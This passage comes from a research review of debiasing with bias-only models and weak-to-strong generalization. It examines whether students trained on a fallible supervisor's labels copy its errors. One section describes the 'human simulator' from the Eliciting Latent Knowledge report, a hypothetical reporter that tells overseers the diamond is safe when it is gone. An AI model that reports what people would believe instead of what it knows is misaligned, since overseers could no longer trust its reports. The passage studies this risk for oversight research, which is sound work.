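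This kind of training is *bi-level optimization*, because it solves one problem (fitting the two classifiers) inside another (adjusting the two networks). The outer step depends on how the fitted classifiers would change if the networks' scores changed slightly. A closed formula gives this change, and a small penalty on the classifiers' weights keeps it smooth. Training BERT this way takes about 1.3 times as long. At test time the student predicts alone, using a classifier fitted beforehand on a large sample of the training data.

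### Results against a known-bias model

Clark and colleagues tested the method on MNLI-Hard and HANS, with BERT as the student, and on two image tasks. In VQA-CP, a model answers questions about pictures, and the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. The most common answer to "What color is..." is "white" in training and "black" in the test. ImageNet Animals asks which of six groups an animal belongs to, and its test uses photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as a fish on dry land. To find these photographs, the researchers trained a classifier that uses only small patches of an image and kept those where most patches suggested the wrong animal.

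The fourth column below shows an approximate upper bound, the result for a student trained with a bias-only model that people designed for the specific bias in the test. The HANS figure there is the best ensemble result from the same group's 2019 paper. The ImageNet row covers the photographs on which fewer than 5% of the patches gave the right answer.

| Test | Plain training | Mixed Capacity Ensemble | Bias known in advance | Share of the gap closed |
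|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 57.7% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 85% |
| MNLI-Hard | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.8% | 47% |
| HANS | 61.0% | 64.4% | 67.9% | 49% |
| ImageNet Animals | 78.4% | 80.0% | 87.7% | 17% |

The method improved scores on every test, but it came close to the model that knew the bias only on VQA-CP. It also lowered scores less on ordinary data. On ordinary MNLI, the student lost 1.0 point compared with plain training, while the student trained against a known hypothesis-only bias lost 7.4. Clark and colleagues suggest that the smaller loss may mean the method removed only part of the bias. If so, these results support premise 2 for shortcuts that are simple and well known.

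The VQA-CP result also depended on a correction for simple patterns that are part of the task. A question that starts with "How many" needs a number as its answer, and a model can learn this without looking at the picture. The pattern is simple enough that the lower-capacity model may absorb it. The researchers therefore let that model rule out answers to which it gave very low probability, with a threshold that would discard the right answer less than 0.1% of the time on ordinary data. Without this step, accuracy was 66.1%. With neither this step nor the independence constraint, it was 37.3%, far below the accuracy from plain training.

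The independence constraint mattered much less elsewhere. It added 0.3 points on MNLI-Hard and 0.2 on HANS, and lowered accuracy on the hardest ImageNet photographs by about a point. Clark and colleagues think this happened because the student got nearly all of its training examples right, which makes the inner fitting problem degenerate.

The method assumes that overly simple patterns won't hold outside the training data, so it doesn't require knowing the bias in advance. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that some biases may not be simple, but they expect complex biases to matter less because models are less prone to fit them. This expectation conflicts with the objection, because a pattern too complex for BERT may be easy for a much larger student. The experiments can't settle the disagreement, since they used one student per task and tested only shortcuts that someone had already identified.

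### When the bias-only model is too strong

In the same paper, Clark and colleagues tried training the lower-capacity model by itself, freezing it and then training the student with it in an ordinary product of experts. Results were always poor, and sometimes close to random guessing. The likely cause, they write, is that these models were strong enough to learn far more than the bias when trained on their own, so the student avoided valid ways of doing the task. They also tried giving both models the same capacity, which consistently worked badly, and often worse than no debiasing. The model meant to capture the bias often did as well as the student or better on ordinary data, which suggests that it had learned complex patterns that the student should have learned.

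Smaller differences in capacity also mattered. For ImageNet Animals, the lower-capacity model branched off from the early layers of the student's own network. Branching after the first block of layers helped, branching after the second helped slightly less, and branching after the third did harm. For MNLI, branching from BERT's third or sixth layer gave no benefit, possibly because even BERT's lower layers can represent a lot, so the researchers used a simple word-matching network instead.

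Sanh and colleagues varied capacity more systematically. They trained BERT models with 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters on MNLI and used each as the frozen bias-only model for the same 110-million-parameter student. As the bias-only model grew, the student did better on the misleading half of HANS, up to a point. The student's accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell slightly at first and then sharply. With the largest bias-only model, the student got 97% on the misleading half of HANS, 3% on the other half and 28% on MNLI.

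The 97% on the "not entailment" half of HANS doesn't show that the student understood the sentences, because a model that always answered "not entailment" would get 100% on that half and 0% on the other. Overall, the student got 50% on HANS, the same as guessing. On MNLI, a student that had merely failed to learn the task would get about 33%, which is what guessing gives. This student got 28%, which suggests that it had learned to avoid answers that the bias-only model favoured, many of which were right.

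Sanh and colleagues attribute the decline to having fewer examples that teach the student something. A stronger bias-only model is confident and right on more examples, which then teach the student almost nothing, and confident and wrong on fewer. The researchers also compared their groups with an earlier classification of MNLI examples by how they behave during training. The examples on which the bias-only model was confident and wrong fell in a "hard-to-learn" region, which, according to that earlier work, contains a significant share of mislabeled examples.

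A fallible supervisor mislabels some of the training examples. The more true labels a bias-only model predicts, the more of these wrong labels it disagrees with, and PoE training pushes the student hardest on the examples where the bias-only model disagrees with the label.

The worked example with length and tone shows how a student's margin shrinks as the bias-only model gets stronger. Here the bias-only model gets both misleading features, plus a cue that sometimes matches the truth. The cue stands for the part of the task that a stronger model picks up. The table covers inputs on which the cue is right. The second column gives the student's logit for a good answer that is short and unflattering, which the supervisor usually marks as bad. The third column gives how far the bias-only model can exaggerate its logits before the student rejects a good answer that is long and flattering, which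 the supervisor almost always approves.

| How often the cue matches the truth | Student's logit, short and unflattering good answer | Exaggeration that makes the student reject a long, flattering good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless cue) | 0.70 | 85% |
| 80% | 0.24 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.06 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | any |

If the bias-only model's probabilities are exact, the student still gets every answer right until the cue is perfect. But as the cue approaches that point, the student's margin becomes so thin that slight overconfidence in the bias-only model reverses the student's answers. A model is likely to be overconfident on examples it has already seen, and Sanh and colleagues trained their bias-only models on the same data as the student. This may partly explain the collapse at 41.4 million parameters.

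A bias-only model that reproduces the supervisor exactly leaves the student nothing to learn. Its log-odds equal the supervisor's on every input, so the ideal student has log-odds of zero and gives each answer a probability of 50%.

A supervisor that is itself a model would be the perfect bias-only model by the standard of premise 2, because it represents all of its own errors. But it would be useless, because it would also remove the task. A working bias-only model must predict the labels clearly worse than the supervisor does. This limit depends on the supervisor and the task, not on the student, so trainers who double the size of the student can't double the size of the bias-only model to match. If the supervisor's errors include complex ones, this is a good reason to think that premise 2 will remain true as students grow.

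### Weakening the subtraction

One way to keep more of the task is to subtract less of what the bias-only model has learned. Sanh and colleagues added the ordinary training loss to the PoE loss, at 0.3 of its weight. With the 4-million-parameter bias-only model, this raised the student's accuracy on MNLI from 81.4% to 83.3%, but cut it from 56.4% to 41.4% on the misleading half of HANS. The mixture worked better on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. On a version with added distractor sentences, the student scored 54.0 with plain training, 54.9 with PoE alone and 56.8 with the mixture. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the small model had learned more useful information on SQuAD, so it was a mistake to remove all of it.

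*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) describes another way to weaken the subtraction. Its bias-only model is a full-sized BERT trained on only 2,000 randomly chosen MNLI examples. Such a model tends to capture several biases at once, so PoE training effectively discards more examples, and accuracy on ordinary data falls. To counter this, annealing starts with the full subtraction and gradually flattens the bias-only model's probabilities during training. According to the figures that Sanh and colleagues reproduce, annealing raised accuracy on MNLI from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered it on the misleading half of HANS from 55.2% to 47.1%. The paper acknowledges that the student may pick up the biases again late in training.

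Both remedies make sense when the labels are correct, because ordinary training then teaches the task. If a fallible supervisor produced the labels, ordinary training also teaches the supervisor's mistakes, including those the bias-only model had caught.

### Matching the model to the error

All of these methods look for one suitable level of capacity. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that no single level suits every bias. They trained a separate bias-only model for each known shortcut, using only examples that show that shortcut, and tried sizes from a simple classifier up to BERT-base, the same size as the student. They then tested each student on a "challenge set" of examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

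Three of the shortcuts were in MNLI and two were in FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. In FEVER, the claim alone or the evidence alone is often enough to predict the answer. The table shows the student's accuracy on the challenge sets, in percent, for both FEVER shortcuts and two of the MNLI ones. It omits the third MNLI shortcut, a hypothesis that repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise.

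| Bias-only model | Claim alone | Evidence alone | All hypothesis words in premise | Negation in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 88.1 | 28.6 | 77.2 |
| Simple classifier | 87.8 | 94.2 | 38.9 | 77.7 |
| BERT-tiny | 86.9 | 96.0 | 45.3 | 77.1 |
| BERT-mini | 86.8 | 95.0 | 43.0 | 75.2 |
| BERT-small | 87.7 | 94.4 | 40.7 | 73.3 |
| BERT-medium | 87.2 | 94.4 | 36.8 | 72.4 |
| BERT-base | 89.8 | 93.9 | 37.8 | 60.8 |

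The largest bias-only model worked best for the claim shortcut and worst for negation. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and in the overlap column the runs often varied by several points, so the exact ranking of neighbouring sizes means little. The trend is clearest in the negation column, where every increase in size beyond the simple classifier made the student worse. With BERT-base as the bias-only model, the student scored 16 points lower than with no debiasing.

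The BERT-base row also shows that a bias-only model's capacity depends on more than its size. On ordinary MNLI, a student trained with a BERT-base bias-only model for the overlap shortcut still got 82.7%, whereas the student that Sanh and colleagues trained with a smaller bias-only model fell to 28%. Zhao and colleagues trained the BERT-base model only on examples with full word overlap, which probably explains the difference, because the model had less opportunity to learn the rest of the task. But they had to know about the shortcut in advance to pick out those examples.

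A supervisor who makes several kinds of mistakes might therefore need several bias-only models. Zhao and colleagues combined the best one for each shortcut and raised accuracy on HANS from 63.1% to 70.6%, compared with 67.1% for the usual logistic regression. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell from 83.8% to 81.5%. But adding a bias-only model isn't always safe. HANS contains no negated hypotheses, and when they used a BERT-tiny model for negation alone, accuracy on HANS fell to 59.9%. They leave open how to handle conflicts between biases when nobody knows which ones the test contains.

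Another way to improve a bias-only model is to correct its probabilities without making it stronger. A model is *calibrated* if, among the cases where it gives an answer 70% probability, that answer is the label 70% of the time. Xiong and colleagues prove that, for two equally common answers and under the independence assumption, debiasing gets worse as the bias-only model's calibration error grows beyond a threshold. They also measured commonly used bias-only models. On MNLI, the word-overlap model and a BERT trained on 2,000 examples were overconfident, while the model that saw only the hypothesis was underconfident.

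Temperature scaling divides all of the bias-only model's logits by a single number, which changes its confidence but never its answers. Dirichlet calibration applies a more flexible linear adjustment to the log-probabilities and can change the answers. For the overlap model, the calibration error fell from 9.8 to 7.7 with temperature scaling and to 4.5 with Dirichlet calibration. The PoE student's accuracy on HANS rose from 68.1% to 69.1% with temperature scaling and to 70.7% with Dirichlet calibration. On a version of FEVER that removes the claim shortcut, it rose from 62.0% to 63.3% and 65.9%, respectively. It barely changed on MNLI-Hard.

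These gains are modest, and the uncalibrated student's HANS scores varied by about 3 points between runs. Dirichlet calibration also raised the overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so some of the benefit may come from more accurate predictions rather than better-calibrated confidence.

Calibration is practical with a fallible supervisor because it doesn't need true answers. The subtraction depends on how often the supervisor gives each label, which can be measured from the supervisor's own labels. But calibration can't add a feature that the bias-only model lacks. In the example with length and tone, the bias-only model that saw only length was already perfectly calibrated, and the student with access to tone still copied a quarter of the supervisor's answers wrongly.

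### Choosing the capacity without true labels

If too little capacity leaves errors in the student and too much removes the task, the capacity has to be set somewhere in between. All of these studies used true labels to choose that level or to judge the result. Clark and colleagues tuned the weight of the extra loss on examples from the same altered distributions as their test sets. They acknowledge that this is not ideal, and they partly made up for it by using the same weight, 0.2, for every task. But they designed a different lower-capacity model for each task, and they knew which designs had failed. Sanh and colleagues compared bias-only models of different sizes on HANS and MNLI, and Zhao and colleagues chose the bias-only model that gave the best accuracy on each challenge set. Xiong and colleagues had no development set for HANS, so they followed earlier papers and selected models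 on the test set.

A supervisor's labels can't replace these test sets. A student's score against held-out supervisor labels measures how well it imitates the supervisor, and successful debiasing should lower that score. In the example with length and tone, a student that copies the supervisor agrees with the supervisor's usual label on every input, a student that is always right agrees on 75%, and a student that has lost the task agrees on about 50%. Trainers who used this score to choose a bias-only model would choose one that had no effect on the student. They also couldn't tell from a drop in agreement whether the student had lost the supervisor's mistakes or part of the task.

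A small set of trusted labels would help, but many of the differences in these experiments are 2 to 4 points, and telling a 64% student from a 68% student takes roughly a thousand labeled examples. The examples also have to include the kinds of input the supervisor gets wrong.

Settings that work for one error may not carry over to another either. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) tested debiasing methods on seven shortcuts in question answering, including the variant of PoE in which the student scales the bias-only model's contribution. They had to rescale the bias-only models' scores, and the best scale was different for each shortcut. The methods did best on the shortcut they were tuned on, a preference for answers close to the question's words in the passage. When the PoE variant targeted this shortcut, its average score on three other question-answering datasets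 fell by 1.3 points, compared with 3.6 to 8.2 points when it targeted others.

True labels from a different dataset can still mislead, because that dataset may share the same shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues measured a model's reliance on a shortcut by splitting the test questions into those where the shortcut helps and those where it doesn't, then comparing the model's accuracy on the two groups. One method, which lowers the student's confidence on examples that a bias-only model finds easy, raised scores on three other datasets by an average of 2.8 points when it targeted the preference for nearby answers, but it also increased the student's reliance on that shortcut by 1.1 points. Models trained on the other datasets often relied on the same shortcuts as the original model, so higher scores on those datasets were weak evidence that a shortcut was gone. People who check a student's answers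 could cause the same problem if they share the supervisor's habits.

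## What makes a supervisor's errors easy or hard for a student to learn

Premise 3 of the objection is that a more capable student can learn the residual error. That depends on the supervisor as well as the student. *Simulability* is how easily a given student can predict a given supervisor's errors, so the same errors can be easy for one student to learn and hard for another.

A large network can memorize almost any set of labels, but it can predict a supervisor's errors on new examples only if it finds the pattern behind them. Simulability therefore differs from capacity. It also differs from knowledge of the task, since two students may judge essays equally well when only one has seen thousands of essays that this supervisor graded. Burns and colleagues conjecture that the better imitator of two such students will do worse after ordinary training on the supervisor's labels. The amount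 of data also matters, because a student might learn a supervisor's habits from a million labels but not from a thousand.

One sign that a student has copied its supervisor's errors is that it agrees with the supervisor on new examples more often than the supervisor is right. If the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 new examples and the student agrees with it on 90, the student must have made at least 20 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

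### Errors that a student can copy exactly

In an appendix on error structure, Burns and colleagues built a case in which the student can always reproduce the supervisor. They ran the questions in SciQ, a dataset of science questions, through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal representation of each one as a list of numbers called features. They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the features. The supervisor was a probe that saw only the first k features. It learned from 10,000 correctly labeled examples and then labeled another 13,000 for the students, which were probes that saw more of the features. A student can match such a supervisor perfectly by giving zero weight to every feature the supervisor lacks.

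The students improved little on their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors on test questions much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied many of the mistakes. They did so even though the extra features presumably held information about the right answers. Agreement stayed below 100%, which Burns and colleagues say was probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

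They then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels, randomly flipped to give the same error rate. The students were now substantially more accurate than their labels, as expected when errors are random.

The third version mixed the two kinds of error. Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels from a probe with 300 features. A student with all the features roughly matched the probe's accuracy, which suggests that it filtered out the random flips and learned the probe's predictions, including its mistakes.

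Linear probes don't always copy their supervisors, though. In a separate experiment, AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised linear probes on two DINO models, which had learned to represent images without labels. The probe on the smaller model reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% when trained on true labels, and the probe on the larger model reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9%. The probes closed 58% and 42%, respectively, of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and their accuracy with true labels. The most obvious difference from the SciQ experiment is that AlexNet's features are not a subset of DINO's, so no weighting of DINO's features reproduces AlexNet exactly.

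### Equally frequent errors of different kinds

The probes show that the type of error matters for a simple student. Burns and colleagues also tested this with the language datasets from their main experiments. For each dataset, they flipped some of the true labels in five different ways, each time matching the error rate of a real weak model, and compared the results with the weak model's own labels. The second column below is an interpretation of what a student would have to detect to copy each method's mistakes.

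| Which labels are wrong | What predicts a mistake |
|---|---|
| The weak model's own errors | Whatever the small model failed to learn |
| Random examples | Nothing |
| The longest prompts | Length |
| The shortest prompts | Length |
| Those on which a strong model trained on true labels is least confident | How hard the question is for a strong model |
| Those on which that strong model is most confidently correct | How obvious the right answer is to a strong model |

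All six sets of labels were equally accurate, but Burns and colleagues found that the performance gap recovered varied greatly between them. It is easy to pick errors that students recover from well, such as random ones, but the researchers point out that these are very unlike the mistakes people make.

They also tracked agreement between student and supervisor during training on three datasets. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often outperformed the supervisor at first, then learned its errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training because they learned from the correct labels without learning to predict the errors.

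A bias-only model could handle some of these errors better than others. If the supervisor mislabels long prompts, the student copies the mistakes quickly, but a bias-only model that takes length as input can predict them too, and PoE training can subtract the pattern. The mistakes in the last row are harder to handle because predicting them requires telling which answers are obviously right, and a bias-only model that could do this would have learned much of the task. A strong student already has most of what it needs to predict them. Burns and colleagues did not train with bias-only models, so this is a prediction.

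In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak model's answer to every prompt, in a sentence beginning "I think this is", and then asked the student what it thought. The student could match the labels by repeating that answer, without learning anything about the supervisor. Ordinary training on these prompts gave an average PGR of 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks. Adding a confidence loss, a training term that encourages the student to make confident predictions, gave an average PGR of 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks, though several tasks still showed real gains.

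PoE training would not solve this case either, because a bias-only model that read the added sentence would match the supervisor exactly and leave the student nothing to learn.

### When copying a mistake costs accuracy elsewhere

In the SciQ experiment, the student could copy the supervisor's mistakes without fitting other examples any worse, but often a student can't. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a condition under which a student corrects its supervisor even though none of the mistakes are random, since the supervisor is a fixed rule that always gives the same answer to the same input.

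Suppose the supervisor marks a favorable film review as negative because it contains the word "horrible". Three paraphrases don't contain the word, and the supervisor marks those correctly. A student that gives all four reviews the same answer fits the supervisor's labels best by calling them positive, since that matches three labels instead of one. This corrects the supervisor's mistake.

Lang and colleagues call the underlying property *expansion*. Each input has neighbors, such as its paraphrases. Suppose a large enough group of correctly labeled inputs makes up a share p of all the correctly labeled inputs with the same true answer. Expansion with strength c means that the group's neighbors include more than a share c × p of the mislabeled inputs. If c is close to 1, mislabeled inputs throughout the data have correctly labeled neighbors. The condition only has to hold for groups that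 arise from the answers the student is able to give.

If the student gives every input the same answer as its neighbors and fits the labels reasonably well, their theorem gives

student's true error ≤ student's disagreement with the supervisor + a(1 − 1.5c)

where a is the supervisor's error rate on inputs with that true answer. An extra term covers inputs on which the student is inconsistent. When c is 0, the bound is never lower than the supervisor's own error rate, so it promises no improvement. When c is above 2/3, the last term is negative. The student then has to disagree with the supervisor on some inputs, because its true error can't fall below zero.

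Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews from IMDb. The supervisor called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label if they appeared equally often. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers. To find neighbors, the researchers used language models to write paraphrases. The error rates below are the worst of five training runs, and the bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the theorem.

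| True label of the review | Expansion (c) | Supervisor's error | Student's disagreement with supervisor | Bound on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

On negative reviews, the student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes. On positive reviews, it often disagreed with the supervisor, but its error rate was slightly higher. If the positive-review figures came from a single run, the student corrected the supervisor on about 13 or 14 reviews per 100 and introduced new mistakes on 15 or 16. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that a student has improved. The theory distinguished the two cases correctly, but this is a small test, and Lang and colleagues say their way of measuring expansion is only a heuristic.

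They also describe a weaker student that sees only which words a review contains. It can reproduce the supervisor's labels perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", whereas the SentenceBERT student cannot reproduce them perfectly. This runs against premise 3, since the student with the richer representation copies less. But the SentenceBERT student was only a linear classifier on a frozen representation. A large model that adjusts all its weights could detect both a review's sentiment and the word "horrible". If it learned to treat the review with "horrible" differently from its paraphrases, it could copy the mistake without mislabeling the paraphrases.

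### How much a student gains by disagreeing

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate a student's improvement directly to its disagreement with the supervisor. Their result is for tasks with numerical answers and measures error as the average squared difference. Under their assumptions,

student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit

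where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's after training. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

In the proof, each possible way of answering is a point, and the squared error between two of them is the squared distance between their points. The student can reach only some of the points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest to the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues assume that the truth is reachable and that the reachable points form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The angle at the student's point between the lines to the truth and to the supervisor must then be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student would not have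 been at the nearest reachable point. By Pythagoras, the supervisor's squared distance from the truth is therefore at least the student's squared distance from the truth plus the squared distance between student and supervisor.

The assumptions hold when the student trains a linear layer on top of frozen features that are rich enough to express the truth. They don't hold in general when the whole network is trained, and the theorem doesn't cover classification. A second theorem relaxes the requirement that the student can express the truth and allows limited data, but it adds error terms.

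The misfit is the part of the supervisor's error that the student filters out because it can't express it. Li and Cai found the same filtering for students that are linear in the labels. The most important case for the objection is a misfit of zero, which the SciQ probes approached. If the student can give the same answers as the supervisor, the nearest point it can reach is the supervisor itself, so it copies everything, including the errors.

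In experiments on synthetic data, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also predicted physical properties of molecules, with a full-sized pretrained model as the student and eight much smaller models as supervisors. On one dataset, which measures how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the gain fell short of the misfit in all eight cases, by between 0.04 and 0.17, on errors of a little over 1. The supervisor's error minus the misfit was still useful for choosing a supervisor, because the pairing with the lowest value also had the lowest true error.

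They then swapped the roles, so that the better model supervised the worse one, and the misfit now measured how much accuracy the student lost relative to its supervisor. The same happened without a swap when both models had little pretraining data. In that case, the two-layer supervisor had learned a better representation than the eight-layer student. A student with more capacity is therefore not always the stronger model in this sense, and its disagreement with the supervisor can be an error.

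Two later analyses support parts of this picture. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a supervisor that has learned misleading patterns. In its mathematical model, the student gains more when it is less similar to the supervisor. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyzes linear regression in many dimensions, and finds that the student copies the supervisor's precision on the parts of the task it learns and filters out much of the supervisor's noise on the rest. But the student is still limited by what the supervisor structurally can't express, and to match the supervisor's labels it discards information it could have used.

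### Limited data and early stopping

A student may also fail to copy its supervisor because it has seen too few labels or stopped training too soon. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student and a supervisor with the same capacity and training rule, linear regression run to convergence. Training on m examples restricts the student's solution to a space of m dimensions. With few examples, that space is too small to contain a perfect copy of the supervisor, even though the student could represent one.

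Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study a small neural network that learns from a simpler, linear one. When data is plentiful, the student corrects the supervisor's labels early in training, but further training can make the student worse. Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models, where students improved before they began copying their supervisors. When data is scarce, the student overfits its labels, and the amount of data determines whether the overfitting is harmless.

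The gain from stopping training at the right time can be large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyze networks in which only the last layer learns and the student and supervisor differ only in width. For one simple kind of task, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error by a factor of 10 reduces the student's by a factor of 100. With other stopping times and more varied tasks, the improvement can be smaller or vanish.

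Without true labels, though, choosing when to stop is as hard as choosing a bias-only model's capacity.

### The limit of a very strong student

A November 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal discussion of AI alignment, argues that these protections must eventually fail. It compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. If the reader considers only grammatical sentences, they can't predict the typos, so they learn roughly what the corrected book would have taught. But a reader who could predict the typos would have no reason to ignore them.

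The post argues that whether a student learns its supervisor's errors depends on which hypotheses the student can conceive of. Suppose 90% of a supervisor's answers are good and 10% are bad. A student that can conceive only of a supervisor that is always good or one that is always bad will settle on the first, because it fits better, and will outperform its supervisor. A student that can also conceive of a supervisor that is good 90% of the time will learn to copy the mixture. A student somewhat stronger than its supervisor may not have this third hypothesis. The author compares imitating the supervisor to emulating an old games console, which takes a computer much more powerful than the console. But as the gap between student and supervisor grows, the student should eventually be able to imitate the supervisor, given enough data.

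A simple calculation shows how the student's ability and the amount of data trade off. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student weighs two explanations of its labels. The first is that the labels are the truth with random errors. The second is a detailed model of the supervisor's habits, which predicts the labels better but initially seems less plausible. Each bit of this initial handicap halves the detailed model's plausibility. If the detailed model predicts the labels with error rate e, each label reduces the handicap by an average of H(0.3) − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The table gives the number of labels the detailed model needs to overtake the random-error explanation.

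| Accuracy in predicting the supervisor's labels | Evidence per label (bits) | Labels needed, handicap of 1,000 bits | Labels needed, handicap of 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.07 | 14,300 | 1,400 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 6,300 | 630 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 1,700 | 170 |

With unlimited labels, the handicap stops mattering because it is fixed while the evidence keeps growing. With limited labels, the outcome depends on how a student's capability changes the two columns. A student that has seen much of the supervisor's past behaviour starts with a smaller handicap and probably predicts the labels better. But a student that knows the task well may find the truth an even simpler explanation, which makes the handicap larger. Premise 3 therefore holds with unlimited labels, but in a real training run it depends on whether the student's knowledge of the supervisor or of the task grows faster. PoE training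 reduces the evidence per label only for the patterns that the bias-only model already predicts.

Neural networks don't weigh explicit explanations like this, and the post's author concedes that the model probably understates the role of gradient descent and that how quickly the protection fails is an empirical question. Burns and colleagues found that their strongest students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than their smaller ones did, so the protection was evidently not yet close to failing at those sizes. The post proposes capping the total influence of the supervisor's labels.

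One informal explanation of why strong students outperform weak supervisors is that fine-tuning pulls the student towards the closest behaviour in its pretraining data, which is usually competent human work. The post adds that if the pretraining data also contained many of the weak supervisor's outputs, the closest behaviour might be the supervisor's, which would make copying easy.

### The human simulator

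When the supervisor is a person, the pretraining data contains many examples of that kind of supervisor. The best-known account of what a student might learn from human labels is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would make the diamond appear safe on camera after a thief has taken it. The predictor has to represent the trick internally to forecast the picture correctly, but a person who sees only the picture would not notice it.

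To get at this information, developers could train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state, using easy cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents about the vault into terms people use, so it reports that the diamond is gone. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions alone, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

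The two reporters, the human simulator and the direct translator, give identical answers on the easy cases, so the training loss can't distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find. If people mislabel even some of the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistakes, while the direct translator is penalized for being right. Christiano and colleagues set such mistakes aside in most of their analysis because the problem exists even without them.

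Christiano and colleagues look for a plausible case in which a proposed training method fails, and they count the method as inadequate if they find one. Their argument therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is. In the closest experiment, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into the prompt, which made simulating the supervisor trivial and removed nearly all of the student's gain. Real students would have to work out a person's answer for themselves, which takes knowledge of people that a student never needs when its supervisor is a small model.

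A human simulator would be a hard case for a bias-only model. The mistake about the diamond comes from what the camera leaves out, not from length, word overlap or any other shallow feature of the input. To predict the mistake, a model has to predict what a person would conclude from the video. People are right about most videos, so subtracting such a model's predictions would also remove most of the task.

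## Whether larger students copy more or fewer supervisor errors

Premise 4 is that a more capable student will learn the residual error rather than the truth. A direct test is to train students of different sizes on the same faulty labels, without a bias-only model, and count how many of the supervisor's mistakes each repeats.

### Agreement with the supervisor at different sizes

Burns and colleagues ran this test on models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took roughly ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They measured how often each student gave the supervisor's answer on new questions, both overall and on only the questions the supervisor got wrong. After ordinary training, students of every size often agreed with their supervisors, in many cases clearly more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the mistakes. But larger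 students consistently copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

This surprised the researchers because the larger students had more capacity, were trained to match the supervisor, and weren't stopped early. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. Earlier researchers had found that in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another, students also often failed to match the other model's predictions even when they had enough capacity.

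This is the strongest evidence against premise 4, but agreement on errors depends on how much a student knows as well as how much it copies. The language tasks in these experiments have two possible answers, so a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right. Lower agreement on errors therefore means higher accuracy on the questions that the supervisor gets wrong. Larger models would also do better on those questions after training on true labels, so a student that knows more will appear to copy less.

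The performance gap recovered (PGR) is a rough check on whether larger students copy more or fewer supervisor errors, because its ceiling is the same student trained on correct labels. The table shows how PGR changed as student size increased and the supervisor stayed the same.

| Task | PGR as the student grows |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Rises, often to above 50% for the largest students |
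| Chess puzzles | Falls, from above 40% in the best cases with a small gap; close to zero with the smallest supervisors |
| Which chatbot answer people prefer | Roughly constant, at about 10% |

On the language datasets, the gap was larger for larger students, and they also closed a larger share of it, which extra knowledge alone doesn't guarantee. On chess, larger students closed a smaller share. A chess position has many wrong moves, so a student can avoid the supervisor's wrong move and play a different wrong one, and a low PGR on chess doesn't necessarily mean that students copied the supervisor. Students gained little from being larger on the chatbot task, which is the closest of the three to how developers train models on human judgments.

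A student can learn both the error and the truth, though Premise 4 treats them as alternatives. In a separate experiment on some of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train linear probes on a strong model's internal states. The probes got 72% of test questions right on average. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels before training the probes, the probes got 78%. A model fine-tuned on true labels from the start got 82%. So training on faulty labels made the right answers easier to read from the model's internal states, even though its own answers included some of the supervisor's mistakes.

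### Overfitting to the supervisor within one epoch

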